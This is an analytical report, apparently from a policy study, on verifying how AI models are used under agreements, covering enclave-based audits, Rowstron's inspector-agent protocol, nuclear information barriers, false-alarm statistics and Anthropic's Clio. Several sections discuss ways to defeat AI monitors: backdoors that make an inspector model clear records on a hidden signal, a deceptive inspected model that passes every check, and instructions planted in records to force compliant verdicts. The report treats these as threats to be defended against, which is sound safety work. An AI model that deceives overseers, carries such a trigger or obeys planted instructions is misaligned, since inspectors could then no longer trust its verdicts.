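*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype for a model's owner and an auditor who don't trust each other. The owner wants to hide the weights, and the auditor wants to hide the test questions because an owner who knew them could prepare the model to pass.

The model's owner and the auditor first check the attestation of a newly started TEE. Each then encrypts its own material so that only this TEE can decrypt it. Inside the TEE, the auditor's code tests the model and produces one overall score. The TEE signs a statement that links the score to hashes of the model, the test code and the questions, and publishes the statement in a public log. A customer can later ask for evidence that a reply came from the tested model.

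The prototype ran Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. The team compressed the model to four bits per weight to fit the available memory. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three tests and repeated the runs outside the enclave.

| | In the enclave | Same compressed model, no enclave | Uncompressed model on a GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on knowledge questions | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
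| Toxic outputs | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |

The enclave made little difference to the scores, which vary slightly anyway because the model picks some words at random. Most of the lost accuracy comes from compression and a shorter context. At the prices in the table, using the enclave cost about 48 times as much as using the GPU. The paper gives a figure of 21.7 times, but that matches the run on ordinary processors without an enclave. Schnabl and colleagues expect an overhead of perhaps five times on GPUs that support TEEs, but they have not tested this. Their tests used fixed questions and automatic scoring, which is easier than reading a customer's correspondence for signs of fraud.

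The prototype requires everyone to trust Amazon. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the audit on TEEs from several manufacturers, so that each party can rely on the attestation it prefers. This makes a false score harder to pass off but puts the secrets at greater risk, since one broken TEE is enough to leak them. Each of Cankaya's three computers also holds a copy of the secrets. He accepts this because a compromised computer would still have to get its copy past the comparison and out of a guarded room.

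His design requires the prover's own computer to run the inspection program, so the prover can study the program and practice against it. The enclave used by Schnabl and colleagues can avoid this by keeping the auditor's test hidden from the model's owner.

### Two bits at a time

Whichever machine does the work, its answers disclose something. Information theory limits how much, because a choice among *k* options carries at most log₂ *k* bits. Cankaya cites Agentic Witnessing, an inspector-agent protocol that permits only four answers: true, false, unsure and error. Each answer therefore carries at most two bits, and a thousand carry at most 2,000, or about 250 characters of plain text. Copying a terabyte of model weights this way would take at least four trillion answers.

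The real figure is usually lower, because an expected answer gives little information. If 97 per cent of the answers are "false" and the other three options share the rest equally, each answer carries about 0.24 bits on average, and a thousand answers carry about 240 bits.

But the limit applies only to the amount of information. One bit is enough to reveal whether a country's defence ministry used a particular model on a particular night. A verifier who can choose the questions can also combine small answers into a large secret. Twenty yes-or-no questions, each halving the list, can pick out one customer from a million. The verifier could also read a 256-bit encryption key by asking about one bit at a time, which would take 256 questions from an allowance of a thousand.

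The prover therefore needs to control what the verifier asks as well as how often. The parties could agree on one question in advance, such as whether a record shows a blacklisted use, and apply it only to randomly chosen records. Random selection protects the prover too, because a verifier who could pick the records might use a harmless-looking question to learn about a particular customer.

A refusal to answer also reveals information. Cankaya notes that the verifier's computer could deliberately give a wrong result, which would block the release and leak one bit. If the verifier sees which answers are missing, the total leak can exceed one bit per fault. The positions of ten faults among a thousand answers could alone carry about 78 bits. Pointing to one suspicious record among 3,000 discloses about 12 bits, which the prover presumably accepts when it signs the agreement.

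Nuclear inspectors also face the question of what a permitted answer reveals. *Information Theoretic Metric of Verification System Performance*, by Reinhardt, Hamel and colleagues, proposed a common measure for comparing verification technologies. Ideally, the permitted output would not change the inspector's beliefs about the secret design.

### Warheads behind a barrier

A country that agrees to dismantle a nuclear warhead has to convince an inspector that the object in the container is a real warhead without revealing its design. Measuring the object's radiation would help, but a detailed measurement is classified. American laboratories therefore developed information barriers, which measure the radiation and show the inspector only the conclusion.

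Brookhaven National Laboratory built one of the first information barriers, called CIVET, in the early 1990s. A detector recorded gamma rays from the object being inspected, and the inspector saw only a go or no-go result. *Study of the CIVET Design of a Trusted Processor for Non-intrusive Measurements* (Vanier, Zuhoski and colleagues, 2001) describes a deliberately simple computer with one custom circuit board and no operating system. Its only memory was on four cards. One held the program, and another, supplied by the inspecting side, held codes that the machine used to check every instruction before running it. According to *Building a dedicated information barrier system for warhead and sensitive item verification* (1999), American officials used CIVET on warheads and their components in exercises and demonstrations.

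Sandia National Laboratories followed with TRIS, which compares an object with a stored template. Seager, Mitchell and colleagues (2001), in *Trusted Radiation Identification System*, explain that the device sorts the gamma rays it detects into 17 energy bands and subtracts the background. For each band, it squares the difference from the template and divides by the variance expected from chance and from normal differences between warheads. It then adds up the results and divides the total by roughly the number of bands. Ordinary variation gives a value near one, and the device confirms a match if the value is below four.

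TRIS keeps the secret measurements on a "red" processor, which a steel plate separates from the "black" processor that runs the display. During a measurement, only whole-number codes pass between the two, sent as light through pinholes in the plate, and each code brings up a prewritten message. Because the host country supplies the equipment, the inspector checks the software's hash and scans the case's welds, which have unique crystal patterns.

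Even these machines were hard to trust. Russian experts who studied CIVET with Vanier and colleagues worried about memory chips disguised as capacitors, hidden transmitters and a radiation source behind the wall. Their countermeasures included special clothing for the inspectors and checks on spectacles and hearing aids. In *Next Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System (NG-TRIS)*, Weber, Strother and colleagues found that the first TRIS had a signal analyser outside its protected case and a chip whose data the software check didn't cover. Sandia finished a second version in 2011. In *Third Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System (3G-TRIS)*, Hamel, Hammon and colleagues (2024) presented a third with the same red and black halves.

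Britain and Norway designed barriers together and, according to the UK government (2010), first tested two prototypes in the field in June 2009, at a mock dismantlement facility. This is a useful precedent for the auditing environment because it shows that countries can cooperate on a machine that handles one side's secrets. It is much weaker evidence that they could cooperate on one that runs a language model. Cankaya notes that arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

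The nuclear task is also easier to define than detecting fraud. Physics fixes the energies of the gamma rays that a plutonium isotope emits, and the host can't change them. Seventeen numbers and a threshold are enough for a comparison. Fraud has no fixed signature like this, because a fraudster can phrase the same request in many ways.

*Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Barak and colleagues, 2020) points out that TRIS inspectors can never look at any part of the template, so they struggle to confirm that it came from a genuine warhead. The paper proposes storing the template on punched cards, with public masks that reveal selected features and cover the rest. If an AI prover offered its own secret examples of "normal use" for comparison, inspectors would likewise struggle to confirm that the examples were genuine.

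### One verdict from three machines

TRIS can tolerate small differences because it compares a single number with a wide threshold. But an inspector agent may write hundreds of words of reasoning before reaching a verdict, so the rounding differences that complicate reruns could also lead three honest computers to disagree about the same email.

Even rare disagreements would be a burden. If each computer strayed from the correct output once in a thousand records, independently of the others, about three records in a thousand would produce a mismatch. At a million records a day, that is 3,000 investigations daily, and a deliberate fault would be easy to hide among them. Comparing only the final verdicts would remove many mismatches, since differently worded reasoning often reaches the same conclusion. The computers would still disagree on borderline cases. Labeling those cases "unsure" doesn't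 solve this, because some cases will then fall on the border between "unsure" and "true".

The parties therefore need the inspector to behave identically on all three computers, which must use the same weights, instructions and records in the same order. They must also make the same choice wherever the model would normally choose at random, and any tools must return the same results. Cankaya cites Verde, a system that obtained identical outputs on several types of Nvidia GPU by fixing the order of the arithmetic and using 32-bit numbers. But those chips all come from Nvidia, and Cankaya's design calls for different chips that run largely different code.

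Whole-number arithmetic may be the easier route, because the order of addition doesn't change the result as long as the numbers stay within the range the machine can store. Unlike a commercial service, an inspector has no floating-point original to match, so the parties could adopt a whole-number version from the start and accept some loss of quality.

Requiring identical verdicts from all three machines would protect the parties from a tampered computer, but not from a bad inspection model, because machines running the same model share its blind spots and any back door its maker put there. Using three different models would reduce that risk, but they would sometimes disagree about what counts as fraud even when every machine worked perfectly.

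## How an inspector agent reaches a verdict, and how far it can be trusted

The three computers in the auditing environment can run any inspection program that both parties have signed. For a rule against fraud, the program must read the customer's request and the email and return an answer. The program might be a list lookup that takes a fraction of a second, or an agent that spends an hour going through files. Simpler programs are easier to predict but can answer fewer questions.

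### From a lookup to an agent

A lookup can check whether a model's fingerprint is on a whitelist, or whether a customer has clearance for a restricted subject. It gives the same answer every time, so its errors come from the list and from the definition of a match. For example, saving an approved model in a different number format changes its fingerprint, and the lookup will reject the model until someone adds the new version. A list of banned phrases is much easier to evade. The email about the supplier's bank details may contain no suspicious words, since honest suppliers also change banks.

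A trained classifier learns from labelled examples how to score new items, and flags those that score above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more violations but raises more false alarms. Cankaya notes that internet platforms have used software to moderate content for decades, but warns that keyword matching and simple pattern recognition can fail on unfamiliar cases, especially when someone is trying to fool them. A classifier that had learnt to associate fraud with urgent requests about bank details would flag the training company's exercises and miss a fraudster who showed no urgency.

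A language-model judge reads the record and the rule, which is written in ordinary words, and writes an assessment. Nobody has to collect thousands of examples first, and the parties can change the rule by rewriting it. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) recommends language models for questions too open-ended to express as a zero-knowledge proof, such as whether a program has unsafe dependencies. The judge can also use context, such as a line in the request explaining that the email is for a staff exercise, but a fraudster can write that line too. A judge also sometimes reports things that aren't in the record.

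An inspector agent is a judge with tools. It can list, open and search files, and choose its next step based on what it finds. For the email, it could look up other requests from the same account. If the parties let it run code, it could test whether a program works as documented. It typically errs by looking in the wrong place or stopping too early.

### An auditor for private code

*Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) describes a working prototype of such an agent. The prover's program holds the private files. The auditor, a language model with tools, is meant to run in a TEE, a protected area of a processor. The verifier's program cannot see the files and can only ask the auditor questions.

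Before the audit, the prover hashes every file and signs the list of hashes. The verifier's program, which also uses a language model, breaks a broad question into narrow ones. To find out whether some code implements the system in a research paper, it might ask whether the code contains a particular component. The auditor lists, reads and searches files to answer each narrow question, and stops the audit if a file doesn't match its hash. Its answers are true, false, unsure or error, and a fixed filter blocks any other output. The verifier's program uses each answer to choose the next question, and finally writes a verdict on the broad question.

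The prover and the auditor also keep a running hash of their exchange. Each new hash covers the previous hash, the latest request and its result, so changing an early step would change every later hash. The prover countersigns each answer to confirm which evidence it showed. The auditor's reasoning goes into a log that only the prover can decrypt, for use in a later dispute. Rowstron checked the protocol with two formal verification tools and confirmed that a prover cannot later deny what it showed. Those proofs cover the record of the audit but don't show whether the auditor's conclusion was right.

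To test the auditor's judgement, Rowstron used the public code of 21 computer science papers and treated it as private. The auditor ran on Gemini 3 Pro Preview, a Google model accessed over the internet, and Rowstron only simulated the protected hardware. He asked five questions about each set of code, then repeated the audit with each set paired with a wrong paper picked at random from the 21.

| Question | With the right paper | With a wrong paper | Answers that changed |
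|---|---|---|---|
| Does the code implement the paper? | 18 yes, 2 partly, 1 no | 21 no | 20, as they should |
| Is there good evidence that the paper's results came from this code? | 19 yes, 2 no | 21 no | 19, as they should |
| Is the code complete, tested and working? | 17 yes, 4 no | 15 yes, 6 no | 6 |
| Is it production or prototype quality? | 5 production, 16 prototype | 7 production, 14 prototype | 4 |
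| Is its cryptography correct? | 5 yes, 14 no, 2 not applicable | 7 yes, 9 no, 5 not applicable | 8 |

The auditor rejected all 21 wrong papers. If they were a fair sample of such mismatches, this result shows with 95 per cent confidence that the detection rate is above about 87 per cent. But a real cheater would submit something much closer to the declared system. One early audit involved a subtler difference. Rowstron's draft paper described limits on the number of questions, but he had not yet programmed them when he ran the auditor on his own code. The auditor reported that the limits were missing.

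When the auditor was given the right papers, five of its answers to the first two questions were not the expected "yes". Rowstron checked them and thought all five were correct. One project's paper described an Android version, but the code included no Android software. According to another paper, its experiments were in a separate branch of the code, which the auditor apparently had not received. The auditor's answer was right for the files it saw, but would have misled anyone who took it as a verdict on the whole project.

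The last three questions don't depend on the paper, so a consistent auditor would have answered them the same way both times. This auditor changed 18 of 63 answers, or 29 per cent. (Rowstron says less than 20 per cent, which fits if the total includes all 105 answers.) He found that most of the changed verdicts were borderline. An inspector this inconsistent would be hard to use in a treaty, because a prover could reasonably ask for a second run.

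Rowstron also had Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, answer the same questions with full access to the code and papers. It agreed with the auditor on the first two questions but disagreed on 11 of the 63 answers to the other questions. In several of these cases, the auditor had reported security flaws for which Gemini CLI found no evidence. The auditor had also missed one project's C++ tests because it assumed the project was written in Python. It had judged another project complete although, according to Gemini CLI, the source files were empty shells. The auditor had already found that this project's code did not implement its paper, but it does not carry findings over from one question to the next.

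Agreement between the two systems is weaker evidence than it looks. Gemini CLI used the same underlying model as the auditor, so the two could make the same mistakes, and it also had access to the auditor's verdicts. Rowstron did not check every verdict by hand.

Audits took between 20 and 85 minutes and averaged 56, nearly all of it spent waiting for the language model. A verifier who wanted to examine a million records a day would need nearly 39,000 audits running at once. A short email would take less time than a whole codebase, but an agent this slow should still see only a small selection of records. Rowstron estimates that a session discloses at most about 80 bits, but he assumes a limit of 40 questions, and seven of the 21 audits took more. He also suggests letting the auditor run code, which this prototype could only read.

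### A demonstration with chip measurements

According to Cankaya, Hausenloy and Li built an inspector from Claude and some supporting software, and had it read a recorded trace of a chip's power draw, utilisation, memory, clock speeds and temperature. The inspector had to decide whether the chip was training a model or running inference, and how large that model was. It returned a verdict, a confidence level and the signals that supported the verdict.

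Neither of these depends on what the text is about. Training and inference put different loads on a chip, and a larger model needs more memory. The demonstration shows how an inspector could cite its evidence for people to check, but it doesn't show that a language model can judge purpose. Cankaya gives no accuracy figures for the demonstration.

Trained classifiers can do similar work without a language model. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* describes one that correctly classified nearly all the workloads in its full test set but did considerably worse on a harder part of it. Over five rounds, the researchers improved the detector and then looked for new ways to evade it. *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?* reports that, under controlled conditions, language-model training produces a distinctive pattern over time in a single chip's power draw. For this task,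 a verifier could use a classifier to raise alarms and a language model to explain them.

### What a clean audit shows when the inspector misses things

The basic sampling formula assumes that the inspector notices every violation. In practice, a random record produces a detection only if it is a violation (probability *p*) and the inspector notices it (probability *s*, the detection rate). The chance of at least one detection in *n* records is therefore 1 − (1 − *ps*)^*n*.

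A clean audit limits only the product *ps*, where *p* is the share of records that contain violations and *s* is the share of those violations the inspector catches. At 95 per cent confidence, *ps* is below about 3/*n* for an audit of *n* records, so *p* could be as high as about 3/(*ns*). After a clean audit of 3,000 records, the limit on *p* is 0.1 per cent if the inspector catches every violation, 0.125 per cent if it catches 80 per cent of them, and 1 per cent if it catches a tenth.

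Cankaya calculates that 100 GPUs, or 0.05 per cent of a fleet of 200,000, could produce nearly 11,000 zero-knowledge proofs a day. If none failed, that would rule out false claims about which model ran in more than 0.028 per cent of the day's 17 billion requests, or about 4.8 million. If an inspector checked the same number of records for banned uses and caught half the violations it saw, it could find none even if about 9.5 million of the day's requests were banned.

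The verifier can estimate *s* by testing the inspector on known violations, but the estimate applies only to violations of the same kind, and *s* is zero for violations disguised in a way that the inspector always fails to detect.

False alarms also make it harder to define a clean result. With a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, 3,000 compliant records have only a 5 per cent chance of producing no alarms. A reviewer will nearly always have to check and dismiss a few flags, and will occasionally dismiss a real violation. The *s* in the formula must therefore cover both inspection and review. If the inspector catches 80 per cent of violations and the reviewer upholds 90 per cent of those, *s* is 72 per cent.

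### A hundred false alarms

Suppose the inspector examines 100,000 records, 10 of which are violations. It detects 80 per cent of the violations and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest. A second, slower inspector then reviews the flagged records and upholds 90 per cent of the real violations and 5 per cent of the false alarms.

| | Violations | Compliant records |
|---|---|---|
| Examined | 10 | 99,990 |
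| Flagged by the first inspector | 8 | about 100 |
| Upheld by the second inspector | about 7 | about 5 |

Only 7 per cent of the first inspector's flags identify actual violations, although it correctly clears 99.9 per cent of compliant records. Violations are so rare that the compliant records it wrongly flags outnumber the violations it catches. After the second review, more than half of the remaining flags identify actual violations.

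Using two stages also saves time. At Rowstron's average of 56 minutes, an agent would need about 100 hours of running time to review the 108 flagged records, compared with roughly 93,000 hours for all 100,000. But the figures in the table assume that the second inspector's mistakes are independent of the first's. A second copy of the same model with the same instructions would probably repeat many of the first's mistakes, so the second inspector should be a different model, or at least have evidence that the first one lacked.

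### Hiding among the false alarms

One objection to inspector agents is that a cheater doesn't have to evade them if it can teach the verifier to ignore them. In the example, the 10 violations raise the number of flags from about 100 to about 108. The count would vary by about 10 between samples by chance, so nobody would notice the increase. After months of harmless flags, the reviewers may stop reading carefully, and the prover can call each new flag a malfunction. A formal procedure for escalating suspicious cases doesn't solve this, because every later step still depends on the unreliable inspector's flags.

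A verifier doesn't have to rely on the number of flags. Each flag points to a particular record that the prover committed to before anyone chose it. On a closer reading, many false alarms will have innocent explanations, while a real violation should still look like one. If the two stages together catch 72 per cent of violations and the misses are independent, the chance that all 10 violations escape is about three in a million. One confirmed finding is enough to expose a prover who depends on secrecy. Cankaya therefore asks for a sufficient chance of detection and a low false-positive rate, not for an inspector that misses nothing.

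The count also becomes more informative over time. Thirty such samples would contain about 240 extra flags on top of an expected 3,000, while chance variation would be only about 55. But the verifier could draw a conclusion from this only if it knew the normal false-alarm rate to within a few per cent. A prover could inflate that rate by supplying strange but harmless records while the parties were testing the system.

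The reply is weakest when a closer reading doesn't settle the matter, for example when the fraudster and the training company send identical requests. A cheater would do best to hide among cases like these. To resolve them, the verifier needs evidence from outside the record, such as the account's other requests or proof that the training company exists.

### When the prover disputes a finding

Cankaya proposes disclosing information step by step. The first step could take place inside the auditing environment, where a second inspector reviews each flag and nothing leaves. If the second inspector upholds the flag, the environment releases the record's hash, and the prover looks up the record and explains it. A verifier who isn't satisfied could then ask for an inspection of related records, such as the rest of the account's requests. People from both sides would read the text in a guarded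 room only if the dispute continued. "Unsure" answers would also have to go to the second inspector, because otherwise a cheater could try to create records that the first inspector is unsure about.

Rowstron's signed transcript would narrow such a dispute to whether the auditor's answer was right, because neither side could deny which files the auditor read or what it answered. But the arrangement favours the prover. Only the prover can open the log of the auditor's reasoning, and it will presumably do so only when that helps its case. It also sees each verdict before countersigning, so it could refuse to sign one it disliked. A treaty would probably need to give a neutral reviewer access to the log and specify what happens if the prover refuses to sign.

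Attaching automatic penalties to an inspector's verdict would be unwise. Cankaya points out that Anthropic deliberately avoids this with Clio, its system for analysing how customers use Claude.

### Whose model does the inspecting

In Rowstron's prototype, the auditor uses an outside language model through an account that the prover supplies, so the prover can choose a provider with which it already has a confidentiality agreement. However, the provider sees some of the private files, and the prover chooses the model that will judge it. A company and its commercial auditor might accept that arrangement, but rival governments would not.

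The alternative is to run an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, inside the protected hardware. Rowstron mentions small models of this kind but considers frontier models significantly better at the work, and his tests used only a frontier model. An open model has a further advantage when one state inspects another, because a government using its own best model as the inspector would have to place the weights on computers in its rival's building, including one that the rival controls.

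Both governments could test an open model on private examples and then sign the exact version they had tested. But tests can't rule out a back door, a hidden behaviour that makes the model clear certain records when a particular signal is present. Cankaya lists detecting back doors in AI systems as an open research question.

The parties could reduce this risk by each nominating a model and sending a record for review if either model flagged it. A back door in one model then couldn't stop the other from flagging a record. All three computers would run both models, so their outputs could still be compared for an exact match. The first stage could produce up to twice as many false alarms. Once the system was running, a third party could also mix in test records with known answers to check whether the error rates had changed since the original tests.

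An inspector might also favour its maker without any back door. A model trained by one company could have learned a bias towards that company's products. It might also rate text from a closely related model as more convincing than the same content in another style. Neither prototype was tested for these effects. Rowstron's audit of his own code is slight evidence against general leniency. He had used Gemini CLI to help write the code, yet the Gemini-based auditor reported the missing question limits, and the final verdict was that his tests of what could be extracted from the system were of low quality.

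A proper test would be fairly simple. Researchers could take one set of known violations, have models from several companies rewrite them, and compare how often the inspector caught each model's version. They could then change only the company name in the records and see whether the verdicts differed.

Cankaya's threat model does not cover a harder case, in which the inspected model is itself deceptive. The model could pursue something its operator never asked for while producing records that match every hash and pass every rerun. An inspector built from the same model might have the same tendency and overlook the evidence. This is another reason to choose an inspector from a different model family, even when the prover is honest.

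### Text written for the inspector

A language model receives both its instructions and the records it inspects as text, so a cheater can plant an instruction to report compliance in those records. Rowstron doesn't think an auditor can avoid reading such passages, because it has to read the files to judge them. The fixed filter on the auditor's output prevents a planted instruction from leaking private files to the verifier, but the instruction can still cause a false verdict.

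Rowstron aims to make any attempt to mislead the auditor detectable. The prover hashes its files before the audit starts, so it can't adapt a planted passage to what the auditor does. Anything the auditor reads becomes part of the signed transcript, and the verifier can ask whether the files contain text aimed at the auditor. If the prover's search tool hides a file that the auditor later opens, the auditor can detect the omission and stop. Rowstron expects these measures to catch a malicious prover with high probability, but he reports no measurements of how often planted instructions succeed.

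A trace deters cheating only if someone eventually looks at it. But a planted instruction that works produces a clean verdict, which gives nobody a reason to investigate. The verifier would therefore need to re-examine some of the records that passed, preferably with a different inspector.

Rowstron's defence also assumes that the prover controls the files. In the email example, the request came from a customer, who hasn't signed the agreement. A planted instruction in the request could come from a fraudster trying to get past the company's own filters, so finding one wouldn't show that the prover had broken the agreement.

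### Reopening old records

A verifier can learn more from the records the prover has kept by using a newer inspector. If the new inspector catches 90 per cent of violations where the old one caught half, a clean audit of 3,000 old records lowers the upper limit on the share of records with violations from 0.2 to about 0.11 per cent. The verifier can also draw a fresh sample from the same period.

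Storage could be expensive. If replies averaged 500 tokens, and each token travelled with about 200 bytes of formatting, Cankaya's example of 17 billion requests a day would generate about 1.7 petabytes of outgoing traffic daily. Plain text would take roughly a fiftieth of that space. The prover could keep only the text if it could regenerate the original network packets exactly, but ordinary operating systems divide data into packets differently from one run to the next. Cankaya says a custom networking system can avoid this, and cites a demonstration that was awaiting publication.

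New inspectors also raise new false alarms. Sampling 100,000 records a day yields 36.5 million records a year, and a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent would produce 36,500 false flags among them. The parties would have to agree that a new inspector applies the rule as it stood when the prover made the record. Otherwise a prover could face accusations over conduct that everyone accepted at the time.

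Cankaya adds in a footnote that the consequences have to come in time to deter cheating. A government that used an approved model for a covert influence campaign before an election might not care much if inspectors discovered it three years later. Retroactive inspection is a stronger deterrent against cheating that takes years to produce results, such as a long research programme.

Cankaya leaves open whether inspectors will benefit as much from progress in AI as the systems they monitor. Better models should understand context more fully and make fewer careless errors, such as mistaking a C++ project for a Python one. They should also be better at writing fraudulent requests that look innocent. The inspector has the advantage of going second, but both governments have to test and approve each new version, and meanwhile a cheater can use the latest model to practise against the old one. The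 longer approval takes, the more time the cheater has to benefit from cheating before a better inspector examines the record.

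## Checking what a model is used for

An inspector agent can only apply a written rule. A rule about use may refer to the content of a request, the task it serves, the identity of the user or the effect in the world. Data centre records are good evidence of the content but much poorer evidence of the other three.

### One request, four questions

Suppose someone asks a model for a program that tests whether strangers can get past a company's login page. If a rule bans writing such programs for anyone, an inspector only has to read the recorded request and reply to tell whether the model broke the rule, and most inspectors would agree.

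Few rules ban all break-ins, because companies pay security firms to break into their systems and report the weaknesses. A more reasonable rule bans only criminal break-ins, so the inspector has to know what the program is for. A paid tester, a student and a thief could all send the same request. The inspector must infer the purpose from the rest of the session or from the account's other requests. For example, earlier messages might discuss the terms of a testing contract, or later ones might ask for help sorting stolen card numbers.

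Identifying the user requires outside evidence, because an account record shows who opened or pays for the account, not who is using it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole a company's keys for AI services, which are passwords that let a program call a model. An attacker used one of the keys against other organisations for about three weeks. Account records from that time would presumably have pointed to the company that owned the key.

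Proof of permission doesn't always show what a model is being used for either. Anthropic also describes an extortionist who broke into companies and claimed that two of them had paid rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 through programmes that pay outsiders for reporting security flaws. They could probably have shown an inspector genuine invitations to test both companies' security.

The login program takes effect outside the data centre, so the records don't show whether anyone ran it, which computer it ran on, or what was lost.

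The rules in Cankaya's illustrative blacklist variously depend on content, task and identity. The ban on helping users without clearance with chemical or biological weapons depends on content and identity. The ban on fraud depends on the task, and the ban on covert influence campaigns depends on both the task and who is behind it. Restating such rules in terms of content would make them easier to check, but a ban on all programs that test login pages, for example, would stop security firms as well as thieves.

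### How Clio sorts conversations

Anthropic built Clio to find out what people use Claude for without having staff read their conversations. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the original version.

A small language model first reads each conversation and answers a question about it, such as what the user asked for. It is instructed to leave out private details. For the login request, it might write that the user wants a program to test the security of a login page.

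Another program converts each summary into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers. Clio then groups the summaries with a standard method called k-means, which places a chosen number of centre points among them, assigns each summary to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. A larger language model reads a sample of summaries from each group and writes a title and description. Finally, Clio arranges the groups, which may number in the thousands, into a hierarchy that analysts can browse.

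In research use, analysts see only the groups. Clio discards any group with too few conversations or accounts, and another model removes any group description that contains private information. Tamkin and colleagues ran an automated privacy check on 5,000 conversations at three stages. It found private information in about 10 per cent of the original conversations, 1.5 per cent of the summaries and none of the group descriptions.

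The team estimated that processing 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, or about a twentieth of a cent each. At that price, summarising all 17 billion daily requests in Cankaya's example would cost about $8 million a day if each request were a separate conversation. That is expensive, but a verifier could afford to check a much larger sample with such a system than with an agent that spends an hour on each case.

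Tamkin and colleagues tested the accuracy of several steps in Clio. Reviewers read real conversations and compared them with Clio's output. The team also had Claude write roughly 39,000 artificial conversations on known topics in 15 languages, then checked whether Clio sorted them under the right topic.

| Test | Ordinary conversations | Harmful or flagged conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate summaries, in 200 real conversations | 93% | 98% |
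| Accurate group titles, in 183 groups | 99% | 96% |
| Artificial conversations sorted under the right topic | 94% | 84% |

Clio's score of 84 per cent is partly due to overlapping topics and to Claude's reluctance to write harmful conversations, which made the test data worse. But even a perfect score would be weak evidence that Clio can detect a disguised fraud, because the test measures how well it recognises undisguised subjects. Claude wrote the artificial conversations to fit a list of topics, and the team varied their length, tone and language but did not describe any attempt to hide their purpose.

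Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio can't determine a user's intentions with certainty or prove that a kind of misuse isn't happening. Because it looks for patterns across many conversations, it is also a poor tool for finding a single request for help with a weapon.

### From a suspicious group to a ban

When Anthropic uses Clio to enforce its rules, the safety team runs it without the usual minimum group sizes and final privacy check, and staff can trace the results to individual accounts. Only a few authorised people may see these results. If a group looks suspicious, members of the safety team review the conversations and decide what to do. Anthropic takes no automatic action based on Clio's groups alone, because some users in a suspicious group may have done nothing wrong.

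A treaty that copied Clio would have to specify one of these two modes, or both in sequence. With the research mode, a verifier could learn roughly how much of a model's use falls into each category but could not identify a violator. The safety mode makes it possible to identify violators because it gives up much of the privacy protection.

Anthropic now calls the system Anthropic Insights. In spring 2026 it let outside researchers from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, use the system to analyse about 250,000 conversations per group with their own questions. The researchers saw only categories and percentages, as a foreign verifier might. Anthropic found that the results were sensitive to how questions were worded, and that errors were hard to catch because nobody could read the conversations behind a category. Some questions that had worked when the researchers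 practised on WildChat, a public collection of chats, produced misleading categories when applied to Claude users' conversations. Governments that test an inspector's questions on sample data before applying them to secret records should expect the same difficulty.

Anthropic reviewed every category by hand before the researchers saw any results. It altered or removed some that described how users got around its safeguards (less than 5 per cent of the categories in each study) and told the researchers what it had changed. This is a sensible precaution in a research partnership, but in an inspection it would let the prover edit the findings.

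The strength of Clio's privacy protection is disputed. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) recovered medical details from up to 65 per cent of the artificial chats they targeted in a local copy of Clio. They argue that an outside audit of Anthropic's pilot does not rule out such leaks. They also note that several other AI providers have built tools for studying usage, and that at least one, URANIA, has a formal privacy guarantee.

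### What misuse classifiers catch

Clio is one of several tools Anthropic uses to find violations. In a March 2025 account of several investigations, Anthropic says it combined Clio with classifiers, which assess requests and replies before or after delivery, and with hierarchical summarisation, which summarises individual interactions and then summarises the summaries. Its investigators also follow up reports from outside. Anthropic says they try to establish what the user was doing and, where the evidence allows, who the user was. The company then bans the accounts and uses what it learns to improve the classifiers.

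Tamkin and colleagues used Clio to look for the classifiers' mistakes. They had Claude rate how concerning each conversation was, treated the ratings as correct, and looked for groups of conversations where the classifiers' results differed from them. The classifiers had wrongly flagged people who wanted help with their CVs, perhaps because CVs are full of personal details and Anthropic bans tracking individuals. They had also flagged combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons monsters and harmless programming questions related to security, which an honest tester of login pages could easily have asked.

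The classifiers also missed some conversations that broke the rules. They flagged 60 per cent of the conversations in a group about writing an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content, and 31 per cent of those in a group about unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes. These percentages only roughly indicate the detection rate, because some conversations in each group may not have broken any rules. Claude may also have refused some of the requests that the classifiers missed.

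Anthropic's more recent figures are counts of enforcement actions. Between January and June 2026, it made 12,614 reports of child sexual abuse material that it had identified by comparing files with hashes of known material, and another 2,018 reports of material that a trained classifier had identified. Neither count includes what the systems missed, so a verifier could not calculate a detection rate from them.

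The figures for appeals have a similar weakness. Between July and December 2025, Anthropic received about 52,000 appeals against account bans and overturned about 1,700 bans, or 3.3 per cent of those appealed. The false-positive rate can't be calculated from these figures, because that requires knowing how many compliant accounts the company examined. Some people banned by mistake presumably didn't appeal, and Anthropic was judging its own decisions.

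### Permitted uses and banned uses

A list of banned uses allows anything not on it, so it tends to miss new kinds of harm. Anthropic tried to compensate for this before the 2024 US elections by using Clio to look for problems it had not anticipated in conversations about politics. Most of the election-related activity that Anthropic then removed was ordinary campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which its policy already prohibited.

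A list of permitted uses, by contrast, forbids legitimate uses that nobody thought to include. If it omits the purposes of 2 per cent of honest requests, a sample of 3,000 records will contain about 60 innocent violations. The parties would have to keep amending the list or let the inspector overlook some breaches, and a cheater could exploit that leniency.

A list of permitted uses is easier to audit when it is short and the tasks have a recognisable form. If a hospital may use a model only to translate discharge letters, an inspector can check that each record contains a letter and its translation. A request for a program to test a login page would stand out, and the inspector wouldn't need to work out whether a thief or a security firm had sent it, as they would with a list of banned uses.

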